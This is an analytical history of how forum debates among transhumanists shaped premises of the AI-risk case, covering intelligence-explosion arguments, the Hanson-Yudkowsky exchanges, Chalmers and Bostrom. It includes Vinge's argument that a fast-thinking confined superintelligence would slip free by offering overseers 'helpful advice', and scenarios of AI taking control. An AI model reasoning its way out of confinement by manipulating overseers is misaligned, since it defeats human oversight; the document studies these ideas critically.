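# How claims from early futurist forums became premises in the case for AI risk

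## The forums and the three premises

The case for catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) holds that machines far more capable than people could kill humanity or take permanent control of its future. Several of its premises have an unusual history. In the 1990s and 2000s, people with an interest in the far future argued over them on mailing lists and blogs, mostly outside universities. Many of these people called themselves transhumanists, meaning that they wanted technology to carry human life and ability well past their present limits. Three of the claims they discussed became premises in the later books and papers:

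1. Once AI systems are about as good as people at AI research, they will improve AI so quickly that it passes from roughly human level to far above it within months (the fast takeoff premise).
2. Neither physics, nor computation, nor the nature of the problems worth solving puts a limit on intelligence, or on what more intelligence can achieve, anywhere near the human level (the no-ceiling premise).
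3. A superintelligence would acquire resources without limit, on Earth and in space (the expansion premise).

A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it. A hard takeoff lasts hours to months, and a soft one lasts years to decades. The usual explanation for a hard takeoff is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI at an increasing rate. The usual argument for the expansion premise is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, such as resources and survival.

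One can accept any of the three premises and reject the others. AI might rise far above the human level but take fifty years to do so, or quickly reach a level just above it and stop improving, or become superintelligent but have only modest goals.

### Ideas older than the forums

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing during the Second World War, coined the term "intelligence explosion." *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, the machine could design still better machines, and the resulting intelligence explosion would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need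 ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

Good's definition implies that the machine can design better machines than people can. If people designed the first one, it can therefore design something better than itself. But Good did not say how large each improvement would be or how much time would pass between one and the next, and the improvements could keep shrinking so that the machines' ability approaches a limit. He also assumed in the definition, without argument, that a mind far above the human level is possible.

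Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and computer scientist at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, took up the idea in the 1980s. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a page on his website, dates his first printed piece on it to January 1983, in the magazine *Omni*. The version people usually quote is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. It predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. Vinge called that event the Singularity, a point past which existing models of the world stop working. He listed four routes to it: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised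 if the Singularity happened before 2005 or after 2030.

He argued by analogy that progress would be fast. Natural selection tests designs in the world, which is slow. Humans can test them in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could run such simulations even faster would outpace humans as humans outpaced other animals. The analogy suggests that progress would speed up, but not by how much.

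Vinge also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running at higher speed, from "strong superhumanity", a mind better in kind. He suggested that a dog's mind might run very fast for a thousand years of dog time without arriving at any human insight. Hardware alone could produce the weak form once a human-level machine existed, and most of the dispute about the no-ceiling premise concerns the strong form.

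Others had made similar claims before either man. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline on the blog LessWrong, collects the early statements. Luke Muehlhauser posted it as lukeprog while running the Singularity Institute, an organisation that works on AI risk. In 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann said that above a critical level of complexity, machines that build machines could make each generation more complex than the last, and that the process could become "explosive". In 1951 Turing expected that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" and would at some stage take control. Good himself had described the explosion in 1959 and added that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

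Good's passage and Vinge's essay hardly mention resources. The closest early example in the timeline is Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), in which a self-improving program comes to seek survival and more resources as means to its ends. The forums inherited the fast takeoff premise with a mechanism but no numbers, and the no-ceiling premise largely as an assumption. The expansion premise, in its general form, looks more like the forums' own work.

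### The lists and the blogs

The oldest of the forums was the Extropians mailing list, home of a techno-optimist and largely libertarian branch of transhumanism. It started in 1991, or "1991 or 1992" in the recollection of More, in *Re: Nextropians*. Max More, a philosopher, was president of the Extropy Institute, the Californian organisation behind it. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post on LessWrong, counts some 130,000 messages by about 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, and 256,000 messages with those of the successor list. Besides More, the regulars included:

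- Robin Hanson, who had worked on AI for Lockheed and NASA before he became an economist;
- Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who joined in 1995;
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had no formal education after high school and began posting as a teenager;
- Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who later joined Bostrom at Oxford;
- Hal Finney, a programmer whom CryptoCoinsNews credits as the first person to receive a Bitcoin transaction.

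*A double feature on the Extropians*, an Effective Altruism Forum post based on a reading of the archive, reports that in 1996 the subscribers had already covered a surprising amount of the current debate about AI and human extinction.

Subscribers had agreed to keep the list's earliest posts private, and the public archive begins in 1996. An idea may have circulated on the list for years before the first public record of it, so claims about whether it originated there are uncertain. The public record does show people working out details that Good and Vinge had left out. They tried to estimate how fast the feedback loop would run, and in a 1998 comment Bostrom already described a superintelligence spreading through space at a large fraction of the speed of light.

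Yudkowsky launched a second list, SL4, around 2000. He and Hanson both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias, which opened in November 2006, and his posts there later became the starting material for the group blog LessWrong.

Writers could reach all of these audiences without peer review. On the lists, readers who disagreed with a message copied it and answered it piece by piece, often within hours. In 1995 More told the Ottawa Citizen that everything he published had to seem to him "within the bounds of scientific possibility". That test excluded impossible ideas such as perpetual motion, but not unlikely ones. LessWrong added votes, which give each comment a score that measures readers' approval.

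This kind of checking worked well on matters of record. In his timeline, lukeprog wrote that all Extropians posts from before 1998 were private. Wei Dai, a veteran of the list, pointed out in the comments that the archive held posts from 1996 and 1997, and lukeprog conceded he had probably got the year wrong.

Forum debate worked less well on the behaviour of machines that nobody had built. In June 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter on AI risk, which Oxford University Press later published. It criticised a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard to train an AI to value human happiness as shown in faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky warned that such a machine might count tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces as happy people. Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, objected on SL4 that a system clever enough to rule the world could not be too stupid to tell a smiley from a human. Yudkowsky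 answered that telling two things apart is easy, and that the danger is that the machine may draw the line between good and bad examples somewhere its makers did not intend. He offered a footnote linking to the rebuttal and wrote, "Let the reader judge." Both men argued seriously and at length, but neither could test his claim by experiment, because no such system existed in 2006.

Several institutes grew out of these circles. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and became founding director of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. In *History of ExI and Foresight?*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked the Extropians how such bodies had found their founders and first funders. In July 2000 he set up the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which built one of the three premises, the intelligence explosion, into its purpose.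 *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) states that the institute aims to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion and "doesn't know exactly when" the explosion will occur. This wording leaves only the date in doubt. To its credit, MIRI also published the main dissent in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a book of their exchanges.

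### The 1998 discussion of Vinge's singularity

In 1998, Hanson ran the most organised attempt to examine these ideas. By his account, thousands of earlier conversations about the singularity had wandered too widely to examine anything. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Vinge replied, and an open debate followed on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September. Hanson had limited comments to 1,500 words each and told subscribers that anyone could join the open part (Hanson, 1998, *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*).

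The thirteen were Gregory Benford, David Brin, Damien Broderick, Bostrom, Alexander Chislenko, Hanson himself, Peter McCluskey, More, Michael Nielsen, Mitchell Porter, Sandberg, Damien Sullivan and Yudkowsky. Several of the most eminent invitees sent nothing, including Good, the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the economist Hal Varian. The scrutiny therefore came mostly from novelists and people already active in futurist circles, though they disagreed sharply with Vinge and with one another.

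In his reply, Vinge reduced his position to two points. Superhuman intelligence was a plausible outcome if technical progress continued for another few years, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Neither point was about speed. He still expected a very fast transition, which he called a plausible side effect, mostly by analogy with past progress. He hoped he was wrong about the speed, since a soft takeoff "would be ever so much safer".

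The debate did change one claim. Vinge had written that things past the singularity were unknowable, but he adopted milder wording after several commenters objected. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, accepted the new wording and tried to move the list's discussion to timing, but that effort stalled. On 11 September, in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Hanson (1998) complained that people saw big, fast change coming but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it, so that "no one view is subject to enough critical analysis to really make progress".

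Yudkowsky replied that Vinge's idea was correct but too abstract to check for flaws, and that someone had to supply a specific model. Hanson answered that Yudkowsky's model rested on such unusual assumptions that it could not substitute for Vinge's. If Vinge would not defend his claims, Hanson would settle for a consensus that no coherent analysis supported them. An hour later Yudkowsky replied that Vinge was busy and that a defence by a supporter ought to count too. On 16 September Hanson gave up trying to hold the group to one concept. Much later, *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprinted eight of the comments as a book chapter.

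### Essential premises, and what could test them

A premise is essential to an argument if, without it, the conclusion no longer follows or becomes much less likely. Vinge's 1993 argument against confining a superintelligence is an example. He asked readers to imagine being confined to their homes, with a narrow data link to masters who think a million times slower than they do. Over years of their own time, he argued, they would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

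This argument does not depend on the fast takeoff premise, since engineers could have spent fifty years building the prisoner. It does not require strong superhumanity either, because the prisoner is an ordinary mind that runs faster. It does require the difference in speed, because otherwise the masters could examine each piece of advice as carefully as the prisoner composed it. It also requires that the prisoner want to leave. Vinge never argued for this, but led readers to assume it by asking them to picture themselves in the house.

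A premise is essential only to a particular argument. Without that premise, the argument fails, but this does not show that its conclusion is false, because a different argument may support it.

Premises also differ in how far observation can test them. Good forecast an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and none was built. That failure does not undermine his reasoning about the intelligence explosion, which did not depend on the date. Vinge's forecast has been correct so far, since the event he predicted did not happen before 2005, but his window does not close until 2030.

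The no-ceiling premise can be partly tested. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it showed that the best human play was not the limit in chess. It did not show how far above human play the limit lies, and other fields need their own evidence. In his 1998 reply, Vinge proposed a different test, based on symptoms of an approaching singularity. If software engineering stayed deterministic, he would bet that complexity would defeat large systems and that no singularity would come. If engineers began to get results from non-deterministic, biological methods, he would take it as a powerful clue that one was on the way. Today's neural networks, which engineers train on data instead of writing rule by rule, fit the second description fairly well. This supports his view that software would not be the barrier, but it is not evidence of how fast a machine would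 improve after passing the human level.

Researchers can observe whether today's AI agents take more computing power or more permissions than a task requires. But the broadest part of the expansion premise concerns what a superintelligence would do over centuries and across space, which no experiment could test beforehand. Anyone who accepts that part does so on the basis of theory.

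## Fast takeoff, from forum posts to equations

Good and Vinge described a feedback loop but did not specify its speed. In November 1996 Yudkowsky, then seventeen, posted a version with numbers to the Extropians list. He had written that a smarter being is better able to invent still smarter beings, so that "everything goes to infinity". Hanson answered that if the difficulty of becoming smarter rises fast enough, smarter beings will take longer over each step than their predecessors did. Yudkowsky replied that he needed no assumption about that difficulty, only "recursive Moore's Law".

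### The recursive doubling argument

Moore's law, as people on the list used the term, is the observation that computers double in speed about every two years. Yudkowsky spelled out his use of it in *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay on his website. The Australian blogger Laurel Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quoted its opening, which runs as follows:

1. Researchers need two years of work to double the speed of computers.
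2. When machines as capable as the researchers take over, the next doubling also takes two years.
3. The machines now run twice as fast, so they get through the following two years of work in one calendar year.
4. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, then six weeks.

The times form the infinite series 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which adds up to four, so computing speed becomes infinite four years after the machines match human researchers. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity.

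No real computer becomes infinitely fast, but the argument does not depend on one. Ten doublings make a computer about a thousand times faster, and in this model the tenth finishes a day and a half before the four years end. A physical limit at that speed would stop the process but would not have slowed it before then. Four years is longer than the hours or months of a hard takeoff, but only two doublings happen in the first three years, and all the rest happen in the last year.

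The weak point is the amount of work. The argument takes for granted that every doubling needs the same two years of it, however many doublings came before. Suppose instead that each doubling takes k times as much work as the last. The machines work at twice the speed after each doubling, so each one takes k/2 times as long as the one before:

| k | Years taken by successive doublings | Long run |
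|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 … | infinite speed after 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 … | infinite speed after 8 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 … | steady doublings, no limit date |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 … | ever slower doublings |

For any k below 2, the total is 4/(2 − k) years. At k = 1.9 that is forty years, and the first ten doublings take sixteen of them. In Yudkowsky's essay, k = 1. His reply to Hanson therefore moved the difficulty to the task of making faster computers. Infinite computing power might overcome any other task, however hard it became, but only if making faster computers does not also become harder.

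Subscribers to the list noticed some of this at once. Hanson replied the next day that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument to show that it doubles every two subjective years (years as the machines experience them). Eugene Leitl denied even the starting figure, because the speed at which computers could move data in and out of memory was hardly rising.

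Two weeks later, Yudkowsky (1996) put the doubling claim first in *Extropian Form Letter*, an outline for a letter introducing newcomers to the singularity. He proposed the title "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough" and explained that the date was meant to stress immediate importance. He called the doubling claim the easiest argument to understand and an "attention-catcher". When someone objected that it was also the easiest to doubt, he wrote in capitals that this was not philosophy but "memetic engineering", the design of ideas so that they spread. Damien Sullivan, then at Caltech, answered that this would backfire because the people most worth persuading were the ones most likely to think about the claim, and if they didn't believe it, they would be less likely to believe everything that followed.

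### The dispute over speed in 1998

Hanson returned to the argument during the debate on Vinge's singularity. Vinge had argued that smarter minds would progress faster because they could run simulations faster. Hanson read this as a claim that the rate of progress rises with the speed of the processors involved. He objected that growth had sped up enormously over the previous hundred thousand years while the human brain ran at the same speed, and that processors had sped up enormously over the last century without much increase in growth.

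In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, which collects the thirteen invited comments, Hanson explained where he thought the infinity came from. People imagine an engineer redesigning itself to be 1% smarter, which lets it do the next redesign faster. They assume that each redesign is equally hard, so the times shrink and the total time for infinitely many redesigns is finite. This is k = 1 again, with smaller steps. Hanson objected that a sensible engineer makes the easiest improvements first. Students learn how to learn, yet the value of another year of schooling eventually falls. Factory workers improve with practice, but more and more slowly. Computer tools had made chip engineers far more productive for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because "while engineers got smarter, their design tasks got harder".

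On 18 September Hanson called Yudkowsky's essay the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. He took it to mean that the time needed to double hardware performance shrinks in proportion to the thinking devoted to it, but he could not tell whose thinking counted. If everyone's thinking counted, the tripling of the world's population since 1930 should have shortened the doubling time, but it had not. If only hardware researchers' thinking counted, their numbers had grown a great deal over half a century without a matching drop in the doubling time. He also did not expect that doubling the number of researchers next year would halve the doubling time.

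This was the best empirical point in the exchange. If a growing workforce produces doublings at a steady rate, each doubling takes more labour than the last, and k is above 1. How far k is above 1 depends on how fast the workforce grew. Hanson did not know, and asked, "Anyone have figures on this?" Neither of the replies reprinted with his message in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998) included any.

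In one of those replies, Sullivan pointed out that the feedback loop already existed, since engineers use each generation of chips to design the next. He expected the loop to continue when machines supplied the ideas as well, but asked why it should then be explosive "as opposed to exponential".

The other was Yudkowsky's. He now described the passage as an illustration of positive feedback, "not a technical argument in favor of it", and agreed that the scenario was not plausible because nothing justified an endless series of doublings. He defended it as a "least-case argument", and thought the real process would be faster because the passage left out quantum computing, nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) and minds that are better and not merely faster. But a simplified case gives a lower limit on the speed of the process only if everything left out would speed it up.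 Hanson replied that rising difficulty would slow it down, and that the passage was in any case by far the most technical argument about timing he had found on Yudkowsky's pages.

Although he had withdrawn the calculation, Yudkowsky made a narrower and more dramatic forecast in the same message. With computing power equal to a human brain and "the assistance of a Manhattan Project", he thought he could build a machine of transhuman scientific ability within five years. The singularity would follow between one hour and one year later. He took the speed of that last stage largely from Eric Drexler, the leading advocate of nanotechnology, and admitted he had only an amateur's grasp of the subject. In his invited comment, he had written that the whole process could take "a fraction of a second" once a self-improving program took off. He offered no calculation for any of these figures.

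More's invited comment separated two assumptions that others had treated as one. The first was that superintelligence would follow human-level AI quickly and almost automatically. More had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he pointed out that many human-level minds already existed and that cognitive scientists had not made themselves smarter. Faster thinking would not help much without better ideas about intelligence. The improvement might take years, decades or even centuries.

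The other assumption is that the world would change within hours, days or at most weeks of a superintelligence arriving. More instead expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", because even a very fast mind would have to wait for experiments, raise money and work with people, companies and slower machines. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they had to reorganise themselves first.

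The doubling model can include waiting time. Suppose a tenth of the first two-year cycle is spent on factories and experiments that faster thinking cannot speed up. The doublings then take 2, 1.1, 0.65 and 0.43 years, and settle towards 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. Speed no longer becomes infinite at a particular date. But growth is still very fast, so this kind of delay is a stronger objection to the claim about hours and days than to the fast takeoff premise as a whole. If half of the first cycle were waiting time, no doubling would ever take less than a year.

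Yudkowsky called More's doubt about the jump to superintelligence the best objection anyone had raised. His reply, *Human AI to superhuman* (Yudkowsky, 1998), started from the idea of a "seed AI", a program written to improve its own code. He argued that an AI that could do everything a person can would be well past the human level, because it would add a computer's speed and accuracy to human abilities. He expected a seed AI to get stuck for a while, probably before it reached the human level, and then to jump past it once it understood its own architecture. He conceded that the human level might be a bottleneck for every kind of mind, since all humans think at roughly the same level. A seed AI could therefore stay there for years while computers grew more powerful, though he thought ten years was the upper limit.

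Vinge, asked which outcome he would bet on, described betting as "really foolish" and then gave an order:

1. a very hard takeoff from fine-grained distributed systems, meaning large numbers of small networked processors;
2. no singularity, because people never get beyond conventional software engineering and complexity defeats them;
3. in a tie, the amplification of human intelligence by computers, and "Metaman", the writer Gregory Stock's picture of humanity and its machines as a single organism, which Vinge expected to bring a very gentle takeoff.

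He gave no probabilities. The hard takeoff he ranked first differed from Yudkowsky's, in which a single program rewrites itself, and he ranked second the possibility that nothing would happen. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), he still treated the length of the transition as an open question and described both soft and hard takeoffs.

### Breakthroughs, bottlenecks and a first set of equations

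Hanson and Yudkowsky kept arguing through September, and their messages contain most of the arguments that later appeared in books. Hanson drew three lessons from history: people try the easy, valuable improvements first; the whole economy improves together, rather than any single creature improving itself alone; and growth comes mainly from many small improvements, because big, easy ones are rare. He asked why an isolated seed AI should find a long stream of big, easy improvements.

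Yudkowsky rejected the comparison. He argued that in human history one thing improves another, as when evolution shapes brains and brains shape tools, whereas a seed AI improves itself, and nothing in nature does that. He also read the history of AI differently, as a handful of big successes "in a vast wasteland of useless failures". The successes he listed ranged from the speech-recognition system HEARSAY II to neural networks and EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that could modify its own rules of thumb. When Hanson asked what he based his forecast on, if not analogy, Yudkowsky answered, in effect, that he had designed the seed AI and this was how he thought it would work. No such program existed, so nobody could check the design against its behaviour.

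Hanson replied to the list of big successes that if most progress in AI came from half a dozen insights, they would all fit on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. This was plainly untrue, he argued, so programmers must depend on many small insights that take years to acquire.

He then offered a model. An AI has a list of ideas for improving itself, each of which either fails or makes it 10% better. As the AI improves, it can test and carry out each idea in less time. But it tries the most promising ideas first, so it must test more and more of them to find one that works. Whether growth speeds up depends on which effect is stronger. Yudkowsky was delighted ("Now _that's_ the kind of argument I wanted to hear!") and accepted the model for an AI at any one level of intelligence. But he objected that some improvements raise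 the level and so give the AI a new list. He compared the AI to a person climbing a ladder, whose arms grow longer at each rung. The climber keeps going as long as the next rung is within reach. Otherwise, waiting is unlikely to help, and the climber needs a push from a programmer.

The ladder explains why Yudkowsky expected either a sudden jump or nothing, but only by assuming that outcome. We can just as easily imagine a climber who takes longer to reach each rung than the one before, as in the k = 3 row of the table.

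At the end of the month, Hanson tried to turn the dispute into mathematics. He described the AI by its computing power, the efficiency of its code, and its intelligence. The growth rate of each would be a function of the current level of all three. Yudkowsky (1998) replied "Exactly" in *AI big wins*, but neither man could say what the three functions were, and the whole dispute depended on them. Yudkowsky wrote that if the successive gains in intelligence add up to a small amount, the AI has hit a bottleneck, and if they add up to a large one, it has made a breakthrough. Hanson said he had hoped for an argument that a breakthrough was plausible, not just one of many logical possibilities.

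Yudkowsky answered that when a quantity's growth rate depends on its size, y′ = f(y), any reasonable function f yields a curve "which is either flat or sharp". This is mathematically wrong. If growth is proportional to the square root of y, then y rises as the square of time, so it keeps rising without ever spiking. If growth is proportional to y itself, the result is ordinary exponential growth, which Yudkowsky used two sentences later to describe technology under human researchers. For technology whose makers grow smarter along with it, he thought y′ = eʸ "more realistic". The solution to that equation does reach infinity at a finite date. But he chose the equation without evidence, and a function that rose less steeply would have produced a different forecast.

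Earlier in the month Yudkowsky had written that he knew no better way to settle the matter than "Lookit this collection of reasonable assumptions, it gives you a Singularity". But the assumption about difficulty determines the result, and the two sides disagree about which values are reasonable.

### The 2008 debate

Ten years later, in late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky had the argument again in a book-length series of Overcoming Bias posts that they later collected. The economist James Miller and Carl Shulman, who worked on AI risk, also contributed. The question was whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom".

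Hanson also thought change could be fast. He saw three eras of past growth, based on foraging, farming and industry, and each new era had grown far faster than the one before. Another speedup of the same size would bring a world economy that doubles in weeks or months instead of about fifteen years. He thought the most likely cause was whole brain emulation, the copying of particular human brains into software that runs on ordinary computers. He expected the gains to spread across a large economy of competing firms that buy, sell and copy one another's advances, and he denied that one project would race ahead of everyone else.

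In Yudkowsky's forecast, a small team finds the last deep insight needed to build a general AI. The program rewrites itself, and within weeks, or perhaps hours, the rest of the world combined cannot match it. The team needs no large industry behind it and might manage with modest hardware. The two men disagreed less about how fast the world would change than about how much of the change could happen in one place, which matters a good deal to who would control the result.

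Much of the debate concerned the number of insights. Yudkowsky's main evidence was human evolution. The human brain is only three to four times as large as a chimpanzee's, and a few million years separate both species from their common ancestor, yet only humans have reached the Moon. Further gains did not require ever more natural selection, so he thought a few changes to the design of a mind could matter enormously and need not become harder to make.

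Hanson attributed human success to sharing. In 1998 he had already argued that general language, together with many practical skills, let people spread innovations in tools, farming and social organisation, and that this caused the human explosion. On that account, an AI that knows little and works alone is like a clever early human with nobody to learn from. The fossil record shows how brain size changed but not how much of human success came from better brains and how much from the culture they made possible, so both men could accept the same facts.

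This led Hanson and Yudkowsky to disagree about how an AI would acquire knowledge. Hanson admired Cyc, Lenat's later project, in which a staff had spent more than twenty years entering common-sense facts by hand. He did not think Cyc would necessarily succeed, but he believed a powerful AI would need a huge stock of knowledge of some kind, which projects would build up slowly and trade. Yudkowsky thought a good architecture would learn this knowledge for itself, and that AIs with different designs would find each other's knowledge hard to use. He also regarded Cyc's entries as little more than labels that only people could interpret.

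Hanson used Douglas Engelbart's team as a historical test case for the feedback loop. Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, set out in the 1960s to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Hanson asked readers to imagine what someone at the time might have forecast for such a team if the logic of the intelligence explosion were sound. The team's inventions spread to the whole industry, but the team itself did not take off. Yudkowsky replied that the loop had been too weak, because a mouse and a text editor save a designer some time but don't change the designer's brain.

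Yudkowsky made the same point about chips in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, one of his debate posts. He asked how much Moore's law would speed up if Intel's engineers received sealed computers from ten years in the future, and thought that anyone who expected a tenfold increase would be badly wrong. This agrees with Hanson's 1998 observation that better tools had not shortened doubling times, but Yudkowsky concluded that the record of present-day engineers is weak evidence about engineers who run on the chips they design, because present-day engineers do most of their thinking with brains that do not get faster.

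The reply is fair, but it also undermines the doubling argument, which began from the history of chips. If that history is no guide to a full feedback loop, it cannot be evidence that such a loop would be fast.

Yudkowsky also compared the process to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The team added material layer by layer and little happened until each fission set off, on average, slightly more than one further fission. From that point the reaction grew by itself. Steady work can thus lead to a sudden change that someone watching the early stages might not have expected. The comparison supports the idea of a threshold, but it doesn't show that growth beyond the threshold would be fast. Fermi's reactor was so slightly above it that the reaction took minutes to double, and the team shut it down without difficulty.

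They also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Hanson wanted to reason from concepts such as growth rates, innovation and trade, which economists had tried out on many past cases. Yudkowsky thought a self-improving mind was too unlike those cases, so one had to reason from how such a mind would work. He had no data on such minds, but Hanson's data might not apply to them.

### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

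Yudkowsky's supporters wanted to turn the blog posts into something academics would read. The outline in the LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity paper* links to the submission guidelines of the journal *Minds and Machines*, lists his debate posts as references, and has a few lines of notes under "the question of FOOM".

The first careful academic treatment of fast takeoff came from an outsider, David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness. His 2010 paper, *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, distinguished two arguments that the forums had often mixed. The speed explosion is the doubling argument, for which he quoted *Staring into the Singularity*. He traced it to a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published eleven years before Yudkowsky posted his version. The intelligence explosion is Good's argument, in which each generation of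 machines is more capable than the last, not just faster.

Chalmers rebuilt Good's argument in three steps. First, there will be human-level AI. Second, it will lead to "AI+", which is more intelligent than any human. Third, AI+ will lead to "AI++", which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Each step holds only without what he called defeaters, such as a disaster or a decision not to build the next system.

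The last step needs a reason to think that the gains will not run out. Chalmers called this reason the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose each system can design one 10% more intelligent than itself. Intelligence then doubles in eight generations and passes a hundred times its starting level in forty-nine. If the gains instead halve each time, to 5%, 2.5% and so on, each system is still more intelligent than the last, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level. The thesis is meant to rule out this case, which Good's argument had left open.

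Chalmers defended the thesis briefly. He thought that small differences in ability often produce large differences in results, and gave the example of Turing, who was not vastly more capable than the average person but helped to invent the computer. The example shows that a slightly better mind can make a discovery that others miss, but the thesis also requires this to hold at every later level, after the earlier minds have made the discoveries within their reach.

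Chalmers also addressed the lack of an agreed unit of intelligence, which leaves "10% more" without a clear meaning. The forums had mostly passed over this problem. He let the argument apply to any capacity that amplifies itself in the required way, and added a premise that the abilities people care about rise along with it. This makes the argument valid without a general measure of intelligence, but someone still has to find such a capacity.

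The thesis is about generations and doesn't specify how long each one takes. If each generation takes ten years, forty-nine of them take almost five centuries. Chalmers wrote that AI+ and AI++ would each come "soon after" the stage before, by which he meant within decades. His conclusion is therefore compatible with a soft takeoff. His is the most careful statement of the argument, and it makes a much weaker claim about speed than the list messages did.

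### Yudkowsky's return to the question

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* is the last chapter of his volume with Hanson. In it, he distinguished Good's idea from general economic speed-up, for which formal models already existed. Hanson had written one in 1998, in which firms could convert computers into workers and the economy doubled in a matter of months. But those workers were copies of people, and the model did not include minds smarter than any human.

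Yudkowsky identified the central quantity as the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much more mental work a system can do each time it spends mental work on getting more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. He reviewed the evidence people had offered, including the growth of the brain in human ancestors, Moore's law and the improvement of chess programs, and still read human evolution as a sign that returns do not fall steeply.

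Yudkowsky's new proposal, however, was that each side should write down its curve for the returns and say which past observations would rule that curve out. This is close to what Hanson had asked of him in 1998. Yudkowsky clearly described the missing measurement in the paper, but he presented it as the next step and did not carry it out himself.

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, put the question in a form that a reader can solve on paper. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the optimization power applied to it, divided by its recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system more intelligent by a given amount. With I for intelligence, O for optimization power and R for recalcitrance,

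dI/dt = O/R.

At first people supply nearly all the effort. The crossover is Bostrom's term for the point when the system begins to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else does. The simplest assumption is that effort after the crossover is proportional to the system's intelligence, so O = cI for some constant c. The outcome then depends on R.

If recalcitrance stays constant, the equation becomes dI/dt = (c/R)I, and its solution is I = I₀e^(ct/R), where I₀ is the intelligence at the crossover. Intelligence doubles at regular intervals of about 0.69R/c.

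If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, it halves whenever intelligence doubles. If its value at the crossover is R₀, then R = R₀I₀/I and the growth rate is proportional to I². The solution is I = I₀/(1 − t/T), with T = R₀/c. Intelligence doubles by T/2, again by 3T/4 and a third time by 7T/8, and becomes infinite at T. If the first doubling takes two years, T is four years.

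Bostrom's equation can exactly reproduce the result in *Staring into the Singularity*. Let k be the factor by which the work required grows from one doubling to the next. When recalcitrance is constant, an increase from 2 to 4 takes twice the work of an increase from 1 to 2, so k = 2. When recalcitrance halves with each doubling, every doubling takes the same work, so k = 1. When recalcitrance rises by half with each doubling, k = 3. Bostrom's equation is far more general than Yudkowsky's sum because it can describe all of these cases, but for that reason it gives no reason to expect one over another.

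The equation also shows that a hard takeoff does not require falling recalcitrance, a point the forum exchanges obscured. If c is large compared with R, intelligence might double every day at constant recalcitrance, and a month of that growth would be explosive. Recalcitrance could also fall steadily but start so high that the first doubling took fifty years. Judging how fast a takeoff would be therefore requires knowing both the level of recalcitrance at the crossover and the direction in which it is moving.

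Bostrom gave reasons to expect recalcitrance (R), the difficulty of improving a system, to be low. A project might lack one crucial piece of software, so that a single discovery greatly improved its system. A system that learned to read well could take in what people have already written. Once the software worked, its owners could buy or rent more computers to run it on. He concluded that a takeoff, if it came, would probably be explosive. These reasons were possibilities, and he had no estimate of R for any existing AI system. The gains he described could also run out, as when a system has already read everything available.

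### Which inputs came from data

The hardware doubling time had the best support of any quantity in these arguments. Bostrom's early paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* gives it as eighteen months, down from the two years that held until about fifteen years earlier. But the whole industry achieved this with growing budgets and staff, so the figure does not show how recalcitrance was changing without the staffing figures that Hanson asked for in 1998.

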